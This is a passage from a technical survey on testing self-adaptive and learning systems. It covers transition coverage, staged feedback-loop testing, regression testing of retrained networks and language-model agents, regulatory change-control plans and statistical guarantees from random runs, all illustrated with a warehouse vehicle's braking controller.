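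Munoz and Baudry instead search for sequences of contexts that are likely to reveal faults. They borrow the idea from civil engineers, who put a model of a building on a shaking table to simulate an earthquake. An "artificial earthquake" for software is a sequence in which at least two consecutive contexts differ greatly. A search program looks for realistic sequences that help to meet a coverage criterion and contain changes as violent as possible. In an experiment with faults inserted into an adaptive web server, both violent and smooth changes helped to reveal faults.

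The braking controller shows why both are useful. The change from dry to icy, a drop of 0.7 in grip, tests how quickly the controller reacts. A gradual drop in grip from 0.45 to 0.35 tests whether it switches mode at the right point.

Another way to shorten the list is to cover pairs of switches. Martou, Duhoux and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Transition Testing in Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, apply this to systems that adapt by turning features on and off. Two features can switch together in four ways: both on, both off, the first on and the second off, or the reverse. The tests must cover all four for every pair of features. Ten independent features have 1,024 configurations and more than a million ordered changes between them, but only 180 double switches.

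Martou and colleagues adapt t-way coverage to changes between configurations. Ordinary pairwise tests of two features need four configurations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where each digit shows whether a feature is off or on. Run in that order, they include only one of the four switches that change both features at once, from 01 to 10. Martou and colleagues found that covering all four takes an average of 7.5 randomly ordered sets of these tests, or 30 configurations. The six-configuration sequence 00, 11, 00, 01, 10, 01 also covers them all. On models of larger systems from a public collection, their test sets were about twice the size of ordinary pairwise sets, and the size grew only logarithmically with the number of features.

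Their main example is an app that warns people about floods and cold weather. It stores an emergency level of 0 for none, 1 for low and 2 for high. Suppose a flood (high) ends just as a cold spell (low) begins:

1. The app turns off the "high" feature. Because "low" will be on in the new configuration, the code sets the level to 1.
2. The app turns on the "low" feature. Because the level is below 2, the code adds 1.
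3. The level is now 2, although the only emergency is a low one.

If the flood ends before the cold spell begins, the level goes from 2 to 0 and then correctly to 1. A tester who checks the configuration "low on, high off" may see the right level or the wrong one, depending on how the app reached it. Ordinary pairwise coverage requires testing the configuration but not the double switch that causes the fault.

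### Testing the feedback loop in stages

How much of an episode a test can exercise depends on which parts of the system are running. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (Hänsel, Vogel and Giese, 2018) proposes three levels of testing. It divides the adaptation logic into four steps that repeat in a loop. The logic monitors the system and its surroundings to update an internal model, analyses the model for problems, plans a change, and executes the change on the real system.

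In one-way testing, the tester supplies a model, runs one or more steps of the loop once, and compares the result with the expected model. For the braking controller, the input might be an estimate of 0.35 in normal mode, and the expected plan would be to switch to cautious mode. Testers can run these tests before the rest of the system exists, and a failure points to a particular step.

Execution is harder to test this way because its effect can be seen only through monitoring. Hänsel and colleagues test the two together by ordering a state and reading it back. If the two states differ, something is wrong. If they match, there may still be two faults that cancel out. For example, the brakes might fail to switch to cautious mode when ordered, while the monitoring code reports the ordered mode instead of the actual one. Monitoring also has to recognise faulty states, which the execution step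 should never create, so the tester needs a way to put the system into one directly.

In-the-loop testing runs analysis and planning repeatedly against a simulation of everything else. The simulation responds to each planned change and supplies the next model. This can reveal errors that depend on accumulated state, which one-way tests with hand-made inputs are likely to miss. The 24 floor changes should be tested at this level because the estimate has to build up over several stops. But the simulation can be wrong. If it updates the grip measurement instantly while the real sensor takes two seconds, the tests will exercise changes in a form the vehicle never experiences.

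Online testing applies the same checks to the real system instead of the simulation, either live or from a recording. The team can also use the recording to check the simulation. If the real vehicle goes through a sequence that the simulation cannot produce, the simulation is incomplete. If that sequence leads to a failure, the team can add it to the tests.

Hänsel and colleagues tried the one-way and in-the-loop levels on a simulated online marketplace whose components crash or disappear. Researchers and students used the simulator to develop adaptation logic, and it helped them find faults. But its random behaviour and basic logging made it difficult to replay interesting sequences automatically. Hänsel and colleagues had not yet tried online testing.

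Testers need to report coverage separately for each level. If they have tested a change from a dry to an icy floor only in simulation, that change is still untested on the real vehicle, where tyres, brakes and sensors also affect the transition.

#### Isolated testing of self-organisation

The components of a self-organising system rearrange themselves, and several adaptation mechanisms often run at once. One mechanism can hide a fault in another by compensating for it, which Eberhardinger and colleagues call error masking. In their power-grid example, an algorithm sorts power plants into groups, and the groups adjust their output to balance supply and demand. If the algorithm forms bad groups, these adjustments may keep the grid running at extra cost, and a tester watching only the grid would see no failure.

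Eberhardinger and colleagues therefore test the grouping algorithm alone and simulate everything around it. They divide its job into detecting that the system needs to reorganise, calculating new groups, and moving the plants into them. Their tests cover the calculation and the move but not yet the detection, so an algorithm could pass them all even if the system reorganises too late or for no reason.

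They also steered the tests towards one operation, which exchanges plants between two groups. When they inserted a fault into this operation, 97.86% of the test sequences showed no failure. They then kept the number of groups constant, so that the algorithm could no longer split or merge them and had to make exchanges. The number of faulty intermediate results rose from 16 to 376, and the share of sequences without a detected failure fell to 70.22%. Code coverage did not change, because the earlier tests had already run the exchange operation.

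### Cases that test sets often miss

Bartel, Baudry and colleagues divide faults in adaptation logic into faults of environmental completeness and faults of adaptation correctness. A braking controller with no suitable response to oil would be incomplete, while one that brakes later on oil would be incorrect. Testing each rule or each floor in turn can find many such faults, but is much less likely to include the following six cases, which a tester should add to the list by name.

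Sometimes the system should not adapt. If the vehicle makes one stop on a patch of frost in a dry aisle, the estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.45, but the controller should stay in normal mode. Rule coverage never requires such a test, because it only requires each rule to fire. In the platoon experiment, the two faulty versions that acted without permission first did so at steps 398 and 3,026, so a short test could easily have missed both faults.

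Two triggers can occur together. At the door of the cold store, for example, the floor turns icy and the light dims. One rule might make the vehicle brake earlier, while another lowers its speed limit because the camera network detects less. The tester should try each trigger alone, both at once, and one while the vehicle is still responding to the other. Hänsel and colleagues exclude changes in the surroundings while the loop is running, so that case needs tests beyond those in their scheme.

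Oscillation means switching back and forth without settling. Suppose the vehicle works at the cold-store door and stops alternately on dry floor and on ice. After a few stops, the estimate swings between about 0.57 and 0.33. The controller stays in cautious mode because returning to normal requires an estimate above 0.6. If the limit were 0.4 in both directions, the vehicle would change mode at every stop. A test that drives onto ice, waits for the estimate to settle and drives back would end in the correct mode each time and would not reveal this oscillation.

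An adaptation can also fail or reverse itself. The controller might order cautious mode just as the brake unit restarts, and the unit might come back in normal mode. If the controller has already recorded the switch as complete, it will not repeat the order, because its rule applies only when the recorded mode is normal. The tester can restart the unit or cut the connection before, during and after the switch, and check that the vehicle retries the switch or stops.

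Misleading data can cause a wrong adaptation even when every sensor works. Suppose a rubber mat with a grip of 0.8 lies beside a loading bay in the cold store. Two stops on the mat raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.63, and the controller returns to normal mode, but the next stop is on ice. The measurements were accurate, but only for the mat. A faulty sensor that always reports a dry floor needs a separate test, because the estimate would then never fall.

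Finally, a system may not return to its earlier behaviour when an earlier condition returns. If the vehicle goes from a dry floor to a wet one, the estimate settles at 0.5 and the controller stays in normal mode. If the vehicle then drives onto ice and back to the same wet floor, the estimate settles at 0.5 again, but the controller stays in cautious mode. This may be acceptable, since the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 is there to prevent oscillation, but the team has to decide whether it is. A tester who marked "wet floor" as covered after the first visit would have no reason to test it again.

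### Judging both the transition and the result

When the vehicle drives onto ice after its estimate has settled on a dry floor, the estimate falls to 0.45 after one stop and 0.28 after two. The vehicle therefore makes its first two stops on ice in normal mode and switches before the third. A tester who looks at the mode after ten stops sees the correct result, although the vehicle could already have hit someone. The emergency app, by contrast, switches features without visible disturbance but ends up with the wrong level. The test oracle therefore has to check the transition and the result separately.

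Checking only the final result can miss faults, as the power-grid experiment shows. Eberhardinger and colleagues inserted four faults into one grouping algorithm and five into another. They checked the groups that each algorithm calculated, then the actual groups after the plants had moved. For the first algorithm, the earlier check revealed all four faults and the later check revealed none. For example, if a faulty calculation leaves out two plants, they receive no instruction to move and stay in their old group, so the final arrangement can still satisfy every rule. For the second algorithm, both checks revealed all five faults, but the later check generally detected fewer of the individual failures.

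A check on the transition usually needs a time limit. Hänsel and colleagues suggest an oracle that allows the system to violate its constraints for at most a certain number of successive states. For the vehicle, the limit might be one stop on ice in normal mode, and the controller would fail that check. Setting the limit requires knowing the hazard, such as how close people come to the vehicle and how fast it drives near the cold-store door.

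The oracle also has to detect when a system should have adapted but did not. The rule-based check of Dadeau and colleagues fails a system that takes an action no eligible rule calls for, but passes one that does not act on an eligible rule. This is deliberate, because their policies recommend actions without requiring them. If an adaptation is essential for safety, the tester needs a temporal property that requires it within a set time.

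Many changes have no specified correct result, so Martou and colleagues propose an oracle that does not need one. It takes the system between the same starting and final configurations by another route, which avoids the suspect double switch, and compares the results. In the emergency app, the direct route gives a level of 2 and the indirect route gives 1, so at least one is wrong. Some changes have no suitable alternative route, but these made up less than 4% of the total in their study, and about 0.4% in systems with nearly 100 features.

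This comparison assumes that a configuration should behave the same however the system reached it. That assumption does not hold for the braking controller, whose mode on a wet floor is designed to depend on whether the vehicle came from a dry floor or from ice. The oracle would report a difference, and an engineer would have to decide whether it was a fault. The comparison would also miss a mistake that all routes share, such as a cautious mode that still brakes too late on ice.

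## Coverage when the system keeps learning

The braking controller described so far has fixed adaptation rules and a single grip estimate, which a tester can set to any value. Suppose the maker replaces it with one that learns when to brake by adjusting several hundred weights after every stop. The tester saves copies after 10, 100 and 1,000 stops and runs the same scenario on each, in which a person steps out on a wet floor and the vehicle has to stop within 2 metres.

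| Stops the controller has learned from | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 m | pass |
| 100 | 1.8 m | pass |
| 1,000 | 2.1 m | fail |

Most of the thousand stops might have been on dry floors, where braking late does no harm, so the controller learned to brake later everywhere. A coverage report that lists only scenarios would show this scenario as covered in all three cases. The learned state is part of the test, so a coverage result applies only to the version of the system that ran the test.

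### What makes a new version

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a report on testing language-model agents, defines an agent by its prompt, tools, language model, model settings and control logic. Changing any of these produces a different agent. The definition doesn't include stored notes, so the warehouse's route planner would count as the same agent after noting that aisle 7 is oily, even though it now sends vehicles another way. For a system that keeps learning, a version record also has to include the memory.

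What a team has to test again depends on what changed.

| What changes | Example | List of obligations | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The camera network trains overnight | Inputs and scenarios stand; neuron measures need recalculating | All tests that use the network |
| Stored memory | The route planner adds a note about aisle 7 | Add cases where the note is correct, outdated or irrelevant | Tests in which the agent could read the note |
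| Training data | The maker adds pictures of hooded workers | Add "hooded person" if it is missing | None until the next training run, then as for weights |
| Tools | The route planner gains control of the cold-store door | Add uses of the tool, and cases where the agent should leave it alone | Tests in which the agent could choose the tool |
| Underlying model | The supplier replaces the language model | Mostly stands | All tests of the agent |

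The team may not know that the system has changed. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of customer requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier has updated the model without telling anyone. A team can guard against this by paying for a fixed model version or by running the same few tests every day.

Agents can also change their own memory. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) reviews work on language models that analyse their failed attempts and save successful ones as reusable skills. Each saved skill can affect later behaviour without a new release.

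### What survives an update

Suppose the camera network has passed tests on all 160 pairs of feature values, and the maker then retrains it overnight. The list of pairs still applies because the warehouse has not changed. The test pictures still contain those pairs, and their human-assigned labels are still correct. But nobody has run the pictures through the retrained network, so its coverage is 0 of 160.

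Running the same pictures again brings coverage back to 100%, whatever the network outputs. Rerunning the same driving scenarios may not, because events in them depend on what the vehicle does. If an old test covered "a person steps out during hard braking", a new version that slows down earlier may never brake hard in that test. If so, the tester needs a different test to cover that event, which is still required.

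Tests that a network passed before an update don't show that it would still pass them afterwards, even if it has improved overall. Suppose the number of correct answers on 1,000 pictures rises from 950 to 960. The update may have corrected ten mistakes and introduced none, or corrected 40 and introduced 30. A tester has to compare the old and new answers for each picture to find out which happened.

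Results from the old version are still useful as a baseline. Bhardwaj proposes storing a record of each run with its input, the agent's version and the time. A team can calculate coverage from these records, or check them against a new rule, without running the agent again. These results describe only the version that produced the records. To compare two versions, the team can reuse the old runs but needs fresh runs of the new version.

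### Choosing what to rerun

Rerunning every test is the safest choice. A computer can often repeat all the picture tests overnight, but repeating thousands of stops with a real vehicle every morning is impractical.

When ordinary software changes, engineers can choose to rerun only the tests that ran the changed lines of code. For a retrained image model, the same rule would select the entire test set, because retraining may change every weight and almost every picture uses most of them. The rule works better when one of an agent's tools changes, because run records show which tests called that tool. It can still miss a test in which the old agent ignored the tool but the new agent would use it.

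Testers can also run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If Monday's and Tuesday's networks disagree on 400 of 50,000 unlabelled pictures, a person needs to inspect only those 400. This finds new mistakes but misses those that both networks make.

When the budget allows only some tests, the most dangerous scenarios should come first, along with tests the old version only just passed and tests for faults the team has fixed before. A random sample of the rest can reveal unexpected problems. If 2% of the remaining tests would now fail, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing all of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 5% chance.

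Coverage of the new version should count only the tests repeated on it. If those tests contain 40 of the 160 pairs, coverage is 25%. The other 120 pairs have results only from an earlier version, and the report should list them separately with that version's name.

The team can also make a harmful change on purpose to check whether a shortened test set detects it. Bhardwaj describes mutations for agents, such as deleting an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool, swapping the model or cutting off part of the context. If an agent without its instruction to avoid closed aisles still passes the shortened set, the team has probably cut too many tests. Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has established at scale whether tests that detect these simple changes also detect more complex faults.

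### Testing the learning process

Repeating tests after each update checks what the system has learned so far. If the system keeps learning after each round of tests, it will soon become a version nobody has tested. Testers therefore also have to test how it learns, by training it on different data, in different orders and from different starting points.

For the learning brake controller, the team might choose three sets of recorded stops, four orders for presenting them and five sets of starting weights. Covering every combination would take 60 training runs, but 20 are enough to cover every pair of choices. After each run, the tester runs the resulting controller through the same safety scenarios. One order should put all the icy stops first, followed by a long period on dry floors, because networks often lose an earlier skill when they train only on new examples.

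NASA researchers studied this problem in flight controllers that learn to keep a damaged aircraft flying. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues noted in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005) that certification required software to behave in service as it had during testing. Using the same starting values in every test would not guarantee this, because a pilot or an onboard computer may restart the learning in flight.

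The starting point matters because many learning methods change the weights in small steps, each chosen to reduce the error. Depending on where they start, these steps may lead to the best solution or end at a worse one that no small step improves. Jacklin and colleagues point out that sensor noise and the controller's own actions also affect the result.

Good performance can disrupt learning. When the aircraft is flying well, the controller hardly changes its commands, so the differences between measurements are mostly sensor noise, and the learning method may start fitting that noise. Engineers tried turning learning off at these times or adding small disturbances to the commands, but Jacklin and colleagues found these fixes very difficult to verify by analysis. The tests for the warehouse vehicle should therefore include weeks of nearly identical gentle stops as well as emergencies.

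*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that the FAA had not yet certified any flight controller that learned in operation. The adaptive controllers in use relied on gain scheduling, in which engineers prepare and test settings for particular flight conditions and a computer selects among them. Jacklin identified the main gap as the lack of a reliable procedure for showing that a controller learns the correct values, remains stable and learns quickly enough.

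The correct values can be hard to define. A unit with six weights needs at least six independent examples to determine them, and two sensors on a wing that measure the same movement don't provide independent information. Even with enough examples, noise can prevent a clear answer. Proofs can show that a system eventually settles, but not how soon, and they rely on a model of the aircraft that may be wrong after damage. Faster learning can make the controller oscillate, so it isn't a simple solution either.

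Jacklin suggested testing the learning method separately, on invented aircraft models with a single known solution. The warehouse team could do the same with a simulated floor whose grip it has set in advance. The team would then know what the controller should learn, and could count how many stops the controller needs to learn it. A pass shows that the method works under known conditions, but not that a large network will learn something safe, because many different sets of weights may fit the data.

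### Approving changes in advance

The FAA-sponsored study of DO-178C recommended limits on what an adaptive system may learn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. It can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for devices that use AI.

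Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the protocol controls the risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may require a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification requires another assessment, but changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment do not count as one.

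A comparable plan for the warehouse vehicle might allow nightly retraining on pictures from the same cameras, but not adding a new kind of vehicle. It could require each new network to pass tests on all 160 pairs and to detect a stated share of hooded workers. Approval would then extend to future networks, but the evidence for each one would still come from testing it.

Setting the pass mark in advance prevents the team from lowering it when a new version fails. But an unsafe version can still pass by luck if the team makes enough attempts. If an unsafe network has a 5% chance of passing, and the team trains 20 such networks independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The protocol should limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

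Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, recommend gradually reducing how much a system can change itself. It can change most during development, less at the customer's site and least in daily operation, where a human supervisor should normally step in if a drastic change is needed. The team can then match the amount of retesting to the amount of change, if it can measure how much the system's behaviour has changed.

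### Tests that change with the system

Erik Fredericks, Betty Cheng and colleagues developed methods for run-time testing, which means testing a system while it is in use, because conditions may change so much that tests written during development no longer apply. Their tool Veritas, published in 2014, adjusts test cases to current conditions, using formulas that score how well the system is meeting its requirements.

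For the warehouse vehicle, a test might expect a stop from 1.0 m/s to take 1.5 metres on a dry floor. As the tyres wear, a run-time test could raise the expected distance slightly, so that normal wear does not cause constant alarms. But if each adjustment raises the expected distance by 1%, the distance doubles after 70 adjustments, although no single adjustment looks alarming. The maximum safe distance therefore has to stay fixed unless people decide to change it.

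Run-time tests must also be safe to perform. Jacklin describes a method that slightly moved the control surfaces of the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle, in flight and measured the response. Engineers used the results to estimate how close the vehicle was to instability. A warehouse vehicle could similarly brake gently in an empty aisle to check its grip estimate. Testing an emergency stop with a person in the vehicle's path would be unsafe, so the most dangerous test obligations still need simulation or a test track.

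Scenario coevolution extends this idea to all of development. In Gabor and colleagues' version, a scenario includes a situation, the system's behaviour, whether it met its goal and how well it performed. Developers or software look for scenarios that the system handles badly, the system trains on them, and the developers or software then have to find harder ones. The team keeps old scenarios that are still valid and checks each new version of the system against them.

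This competition can keep the tests challenging, but a harder test set may cover less. Gabor and colleagues count one set as at least as hard as another if each old scenario has a counterpart in the new set with an equal or better result. This definition compares only results, so with numerical scores, a set containing a single stop on a dry floor with a perfect score would count as "at least as hard" as a hundred stops on ice. Their advice to keep old scenarios helps prevent this, and a fixed list of obligations would show that stops on ice were missing.

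The system and its tests can also share a blind spot. Suppose the search can vary the floor, the lighting and the vehicle's load, but the simulator has no workers in hoods. The tests grow harder and the network improves, but no test ever includes a hooded worker. Run-time tests have the same weakness if, like SCOUT, they rely on the vehicle's own perception system, because a near miss with an undetected person looks like an uneventful drive. An agent that reviews its own attempts has this weakness too. If it wrongly judges a detour through a closed aisle to be a success, it may save the detour as a skill.

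To reduce this risk, Gabor and colleagues want the final system tests to share as little data as possible with the scenarios that developed alongside the system. They also recommend several independent final tests, though they acknowledge that independent data are usually scarce. For the vehicle, the final tests could use pictures from another team and a separate sensor that detects people. Gabor and colleagues report no experiments and say that the proposal has yet to be proved feasible in practice.

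### Coverage of language-model agents

A language-model agent can give different answers even when nothing about it has changed, so a tester has to separate the effects of an update from ordinary variation. Bhardwaj's framework, AgentAssay, combines repeated runs with five measures of coverage:

- Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that it uses in the tests.
- Path coverage is the number of different sequences of actions and tools observed, divided by an estimate of how many are possible.
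- State coverage rises with the number of different internal situations the agent reaches.
- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme tool inputs, such as an empty list or the largest allowed number, that the tests include.
- Model coverage is the share of the intended language models on which the team has tested the agent.

The total number of paths is unknown, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

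estimated paths = *d* + *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

Here, *d* is the number of different paths observed, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the tests reveal 20 paths, eight of them once and four twice, the estimate is 28 and coverage is 71%. If one more run reveals a new path, the estimate rises to 31.1 and coverage falls to 67%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall in this way, which means the measure lacks a basic property of a coverage criterion.

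State coverage has no natural total at all:

state coverage = 1 − e^(−*n* ÷ *λ*)

With *n* = 50 different states, coverage is 63% if the tester sets *λ* to 50 and 39% if *λ* is 100. *λ* is supposed to reflect how many states to expect, but the team needs test results to estimate that.

Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the five values, which is the fifth root of their product, so a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. An agent with full coverage on four measures and no boundary tests scores 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give 80%. With four values of 90% and one of 10%, the geometric mean is 58% and the ordinary average is 74%. Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean so that strong results on some measures cannot hide a serious gap in another. As with WM-Cov's combined score, the team still needs the separate figures.

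To handle random variation, AgentAssay runs each scenario several times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the lower end of the interval is about 79%, so the result is inconclusive. It rises to 83% after 100 runs and to just over 85% after 200, when the agent passes.

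A sequential test can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Each failure counts more heavily against the agent than a success counts in its favour. If the required success rate is 90%, the regression to detect is a drop to 80%, and the error limits are 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed regressions, the agent can pass after 20 successes in a row or fail after five failures in a row, while mixed results take longer.

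These calculations assume that runs are independent and that the agent stays the same between them. If the route planner writes a note during one run and reads it in the next, neither assumption holds. As with the grip estimate, the tester has to either reset the memory before every run or treat the whole sequence of runs as one test and repeat the sequence.

To compare versions, AgentAssay also summarises each run as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost. A statistical test then checks whether the two versions' fingerprints differ. This can reveal a change even if both versions always succeed, but a difference is not necessarily a fault, since the new version might finish in fewer steps.

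Bhardwaj's evaluation used five language models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, with 7,605 runs costing $227 in total. In the comparison of testing methods, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of 100. The reported spread was zero because the agents succeeded in every run, so the test always stopped at the same point. An agent close to the required pass rate would take more runs.

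The report gives the fingerprints a detection rate of 86%, compared with 0% for tests of the pass rate. But the pass rate never fell, so those tests had no drop to detect. Bhardwaj inserted no regressions, leaving that to a later version. Without known changes, correct detections are hard to tell from false alarms. The figures are also inconsistent, since the report elsewhere gives 79% for the fingerprints, and both 94% and 98% for the complete system.

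The claimed 100% saving comes from using only stored runs, which cannot show how a new version behaves. Bhardwaj also proposes that test sets with higher coverage find more faults, and cites the experiments as support. Those experiments report each model's token count, cost and response time, but do not compare coverage with faults found.

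## Deciding whether a scenario set is sufficient

Suppose the warehouse team tests the original fixed-rule braking controller once on each of the 24 floor changes, and every run passes. Coverage is 100%, but the team still has to answer four questions before it can tell whether it has tested enough.

| Question | How the 24 passes could mislead |
|---|---|
| Is the list of cases complete? | It contains no patch of frost in a dry aisle and nobody wearing a hood |
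| Do the important cases carry more weight? | Dry to wet counts as much as dry to icy |
| Did the team try each case often enough? | A controller that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run |
| Could the test oracle detect a failure? | The check looks only at the mode after ten stops, but the vehicle could hit someone at the first |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, repeating a scenario a thousand times won't reveal a failure that the oracle can't detect, and even a perfect oracle can't detect failures in scenarios that were never run.

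### How companies decide to stop testing

Companies that build self-driving vehicles face the same decision with far more scenarios. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing practitioners from nine companies in six countries for about an hour each. None reported an established method for determining when scenario coverage or realism is sufficient.

The companies combine several kinds of evidence to decide whether they have tested enough. Some compare results with requirements set before testing, or with thresholds for collisions, success rates and scenario coverage. Two said they drive until they have enough data and the vehicle consistently behaves as expected. One of these two releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. When it is unclear how much testing is enough, engineers rely partly on experience, and the amount of testing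 sometimes depends on time or money.

Passing a certification test is a minimum, and statistics on human drivers provide a more demanding comparison. One practitioner uses an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the practitioner still found it difficult to define "safe enough" for the argument's top-level claim.

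The practitioners also described problems that more scenarios wouldn't solve. Some failures occur only occasionally, and engineers can't reproduce them. Vehicle logs may be incomplete, which leaves the test oracle with too little data to determine whether a test passed. Software that generates critical scenarios can produce situations that would rarely occur on a road.

Nine interviews can't establish that no company has a better method, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts. But the interviewees had direct experience of testing, mostly at large companies, and the interviews covered acceptance criteria specifically. If a standard method were in common use, at least one interviewee would probably have mentioned it.

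### Scenario coverage and faults in specifications

Coverage is more informative when the list comes from rules that people wrote. In *Evaluating coverage and fault detection capability of scenarios*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues studied executable specifications, which are formal system models that a tool can run. A scenario sets some inputs, advances the model step by step and checks the resulting values.

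One of their examples is a scheduler with three jobs. At each step, it starts a waiting job and marks running jobs as finished if they are complete. A one-step scenario calls every named rule in the specification, so coverage of named rules is 100%. But no job is running when that step begins, so the scenario passes even if a fault prevents the scheduler from ever marking a job as finished. A second step, in which the first job is complete, reveals the fault.

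Bombarda and colleagues therefore added more detailed criteria and measured how well these predict the mutation score. They generated 272 usable test sets from 297 specifications, using random simulation, an evolutionary search and a model checker, which systematically searches a model's possible states. They then inserted eight kinds of fault. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that coverage and mutation score rank the test sets in the same order.

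| What the criterion counts | Rank correlation with mutation score |
|---|---|
| Named rules called | 0.56 |
| Individual rules executed | 0.64 |
| Updates that change a value | 0.66 |
| Branches taken | 0.55 |
| Average of all criteria | 0.60 |

These correlations are moderate, and stronger than most of those reported for neuron coverage. A likely reason is that each rule in a specification describes intended behaviour. By rank correlation, coverage of updates does slightly better than coverage of individual rules. Bombarda and colleagues instead consider coverage of individual rules the best criterion and coverage of updates the worst, because they rank the criteria by how steeply the mutation score rises with coverage, which doesn't show how closely coverage and mutation score are related.

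Bombarda and colleagues also compared test sets of equal size to rule out the effect of size. They used specifications for which the model checker achieved higher coverage than random simulation with the same number and length of scenarios. The model checker's scenarios detected significantly more faults. The researchers attribute this to coverage, but the two methods may also differ in other ways. The statistic printed for branch coverage is larger than the stated number of test sets allows, so that row contains an error.

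All the scenarios came from the specifications, so the study tests how well scenarios exercise the cases on a list, but not whether the list is complete.

### Probabilistic guarantees from random runs

Statistics can help a team decide how many runs it needs. In *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) randomise every input that affects performance and is unknown during development, and keep fixed whatever will be fixed in use. For the warehouse vehicle, the team would vary the floors, loads and order of events but keep the building the same.

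Each run produces one performance figure, such as the longest stopping distance. The tester records the worst figure from *n* runs and uses scenario theory, a method from control engineering, to set a limit on future runs:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ = *β*

Here, *ε* is the largest share of future runs that may be worse than the worst one so far, and 1 − *β* is the confidence in that bound.

The formula comes from considering the worst 2% of all possible runs. A random run has a 98% chance of falling outside that group, so the chance that 500 runs all fall outside it is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Otherwise, at least one of the 500 is in the worst 2%, and at most 2% of future runs can be worse than that one.

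Mandrioli and Maggio applied this to a simulated healthcare service that learns which providers answer requests reliably. They measured the average number of attempts per request in each of 500 runs. The highest average was 2.081, so at least 98% of future runs should stay at or below it, with 99.996% confidence. That average came from run 226, so the last 250 runs didn't change the limit, but they raised the confidence from 99.36% to 99.996%.

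Scenario theory has been compared with two older methods. Monte Carlo estimation averages the results of random runs. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the largest results and uses it to estimate how often even larger ones will occur.

| Method | Main assumptions, besides independent and representative runs | Result for the healthcare service |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Finite variance, and enough runs for the average to settle | About 1.45 attempts on average |
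| Extreme value theory | Finite variance, and enough large results to fit the curve | 0.37% to 0.92% chance of exceeding 1.9 attempts |
| Scenario theory | None about the distribution of results | At most 2.081 attempts in at least 98% of runs |

The Monte Carlo average settled after about 25 runs, but an average can hide rare bad runs. The chance of exceeding 1.9 attempts, estimated with extreme value theory, was 0.92% when Mandrioli and Maggio used the 100 largest results and 0.37% when they used the 25 largest. They found no general rule for choosing how many to use.

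They conclude that scenario theory is the better tool for adaptive software. It requires the weakest assumptions, but it limits only how often future runs exceed the worst observed result, not by how much. The 2% of runs that exceed it could need 2.1 attempts or 50. Extreme value theory is meant to estimate the size of that excess. The case against Monte Carlo is also weaker for figures with known limits. For a pass rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, statisticians can calculate a valid confidence interval from any number of independent runs.

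Mandrioli and Maggio tested video compression on 160 videos and reported 96% confidence that their limit covers 99% of cases, but their formula gives only 80%. They also ran a traffic simulation 300 times with an adaptive routing strategy and 300 times without it. In the worst run with the strategy, journeys took on average 3.02 times as long as on empty roads, compared with 3.06 times in the worst run without it. They conclude that the strategy makes no relevant difference, but it could have shortened journeys in most runs while leaving the worst run almost unchanged.

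### Why rare changes need their own runs

The simplest case is a test that either passes or fails. If the vehicle failed in 1% of runs, its chance of passing 688 independent runs would be 0.99⁶⁸⁸, just under 0.1%. After 688 runs without a failure, the team can therefore claim with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

Now suppose that the change from a dry to an icy floor occurs in 1% of runs. About seven of the 688 will contain it, and there is a 9% chance that three or fewer will. Even after seven passes, the failure rate for this change could be high:

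95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%

A vehicle that failed at a third of changes to ice could have passed all seven. The overall guarantee would still be correct, because these changes occur in only 1% of runs and the overall failure rate would be about 0.33%.

The next table gives the number of consecutive passes needed for lower limits. The last column assumes the team waits for the change to occur at random.

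| Passes with the change | 95% upper limit on its failure rate | Random runs needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 700 |
| 29 | 10% | 2,900 |
| 59 | 5% | 5,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 29,900 |

Driving onto ice deliberately takes much less driving than waiting to encounter it by chance, but the runs must still differ in the ways that actual drives do. If a simulator always produces the same result from the same starting values, repeating one run 299 times provides no more evidence than running it once. The team should draw the speed, load, distance to the obstacle and earlier stops at random for each run.

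Runs also need to be independent, so the team should reset the grip estimate and build up a new random history before each one.

### Weighing severity and exposure

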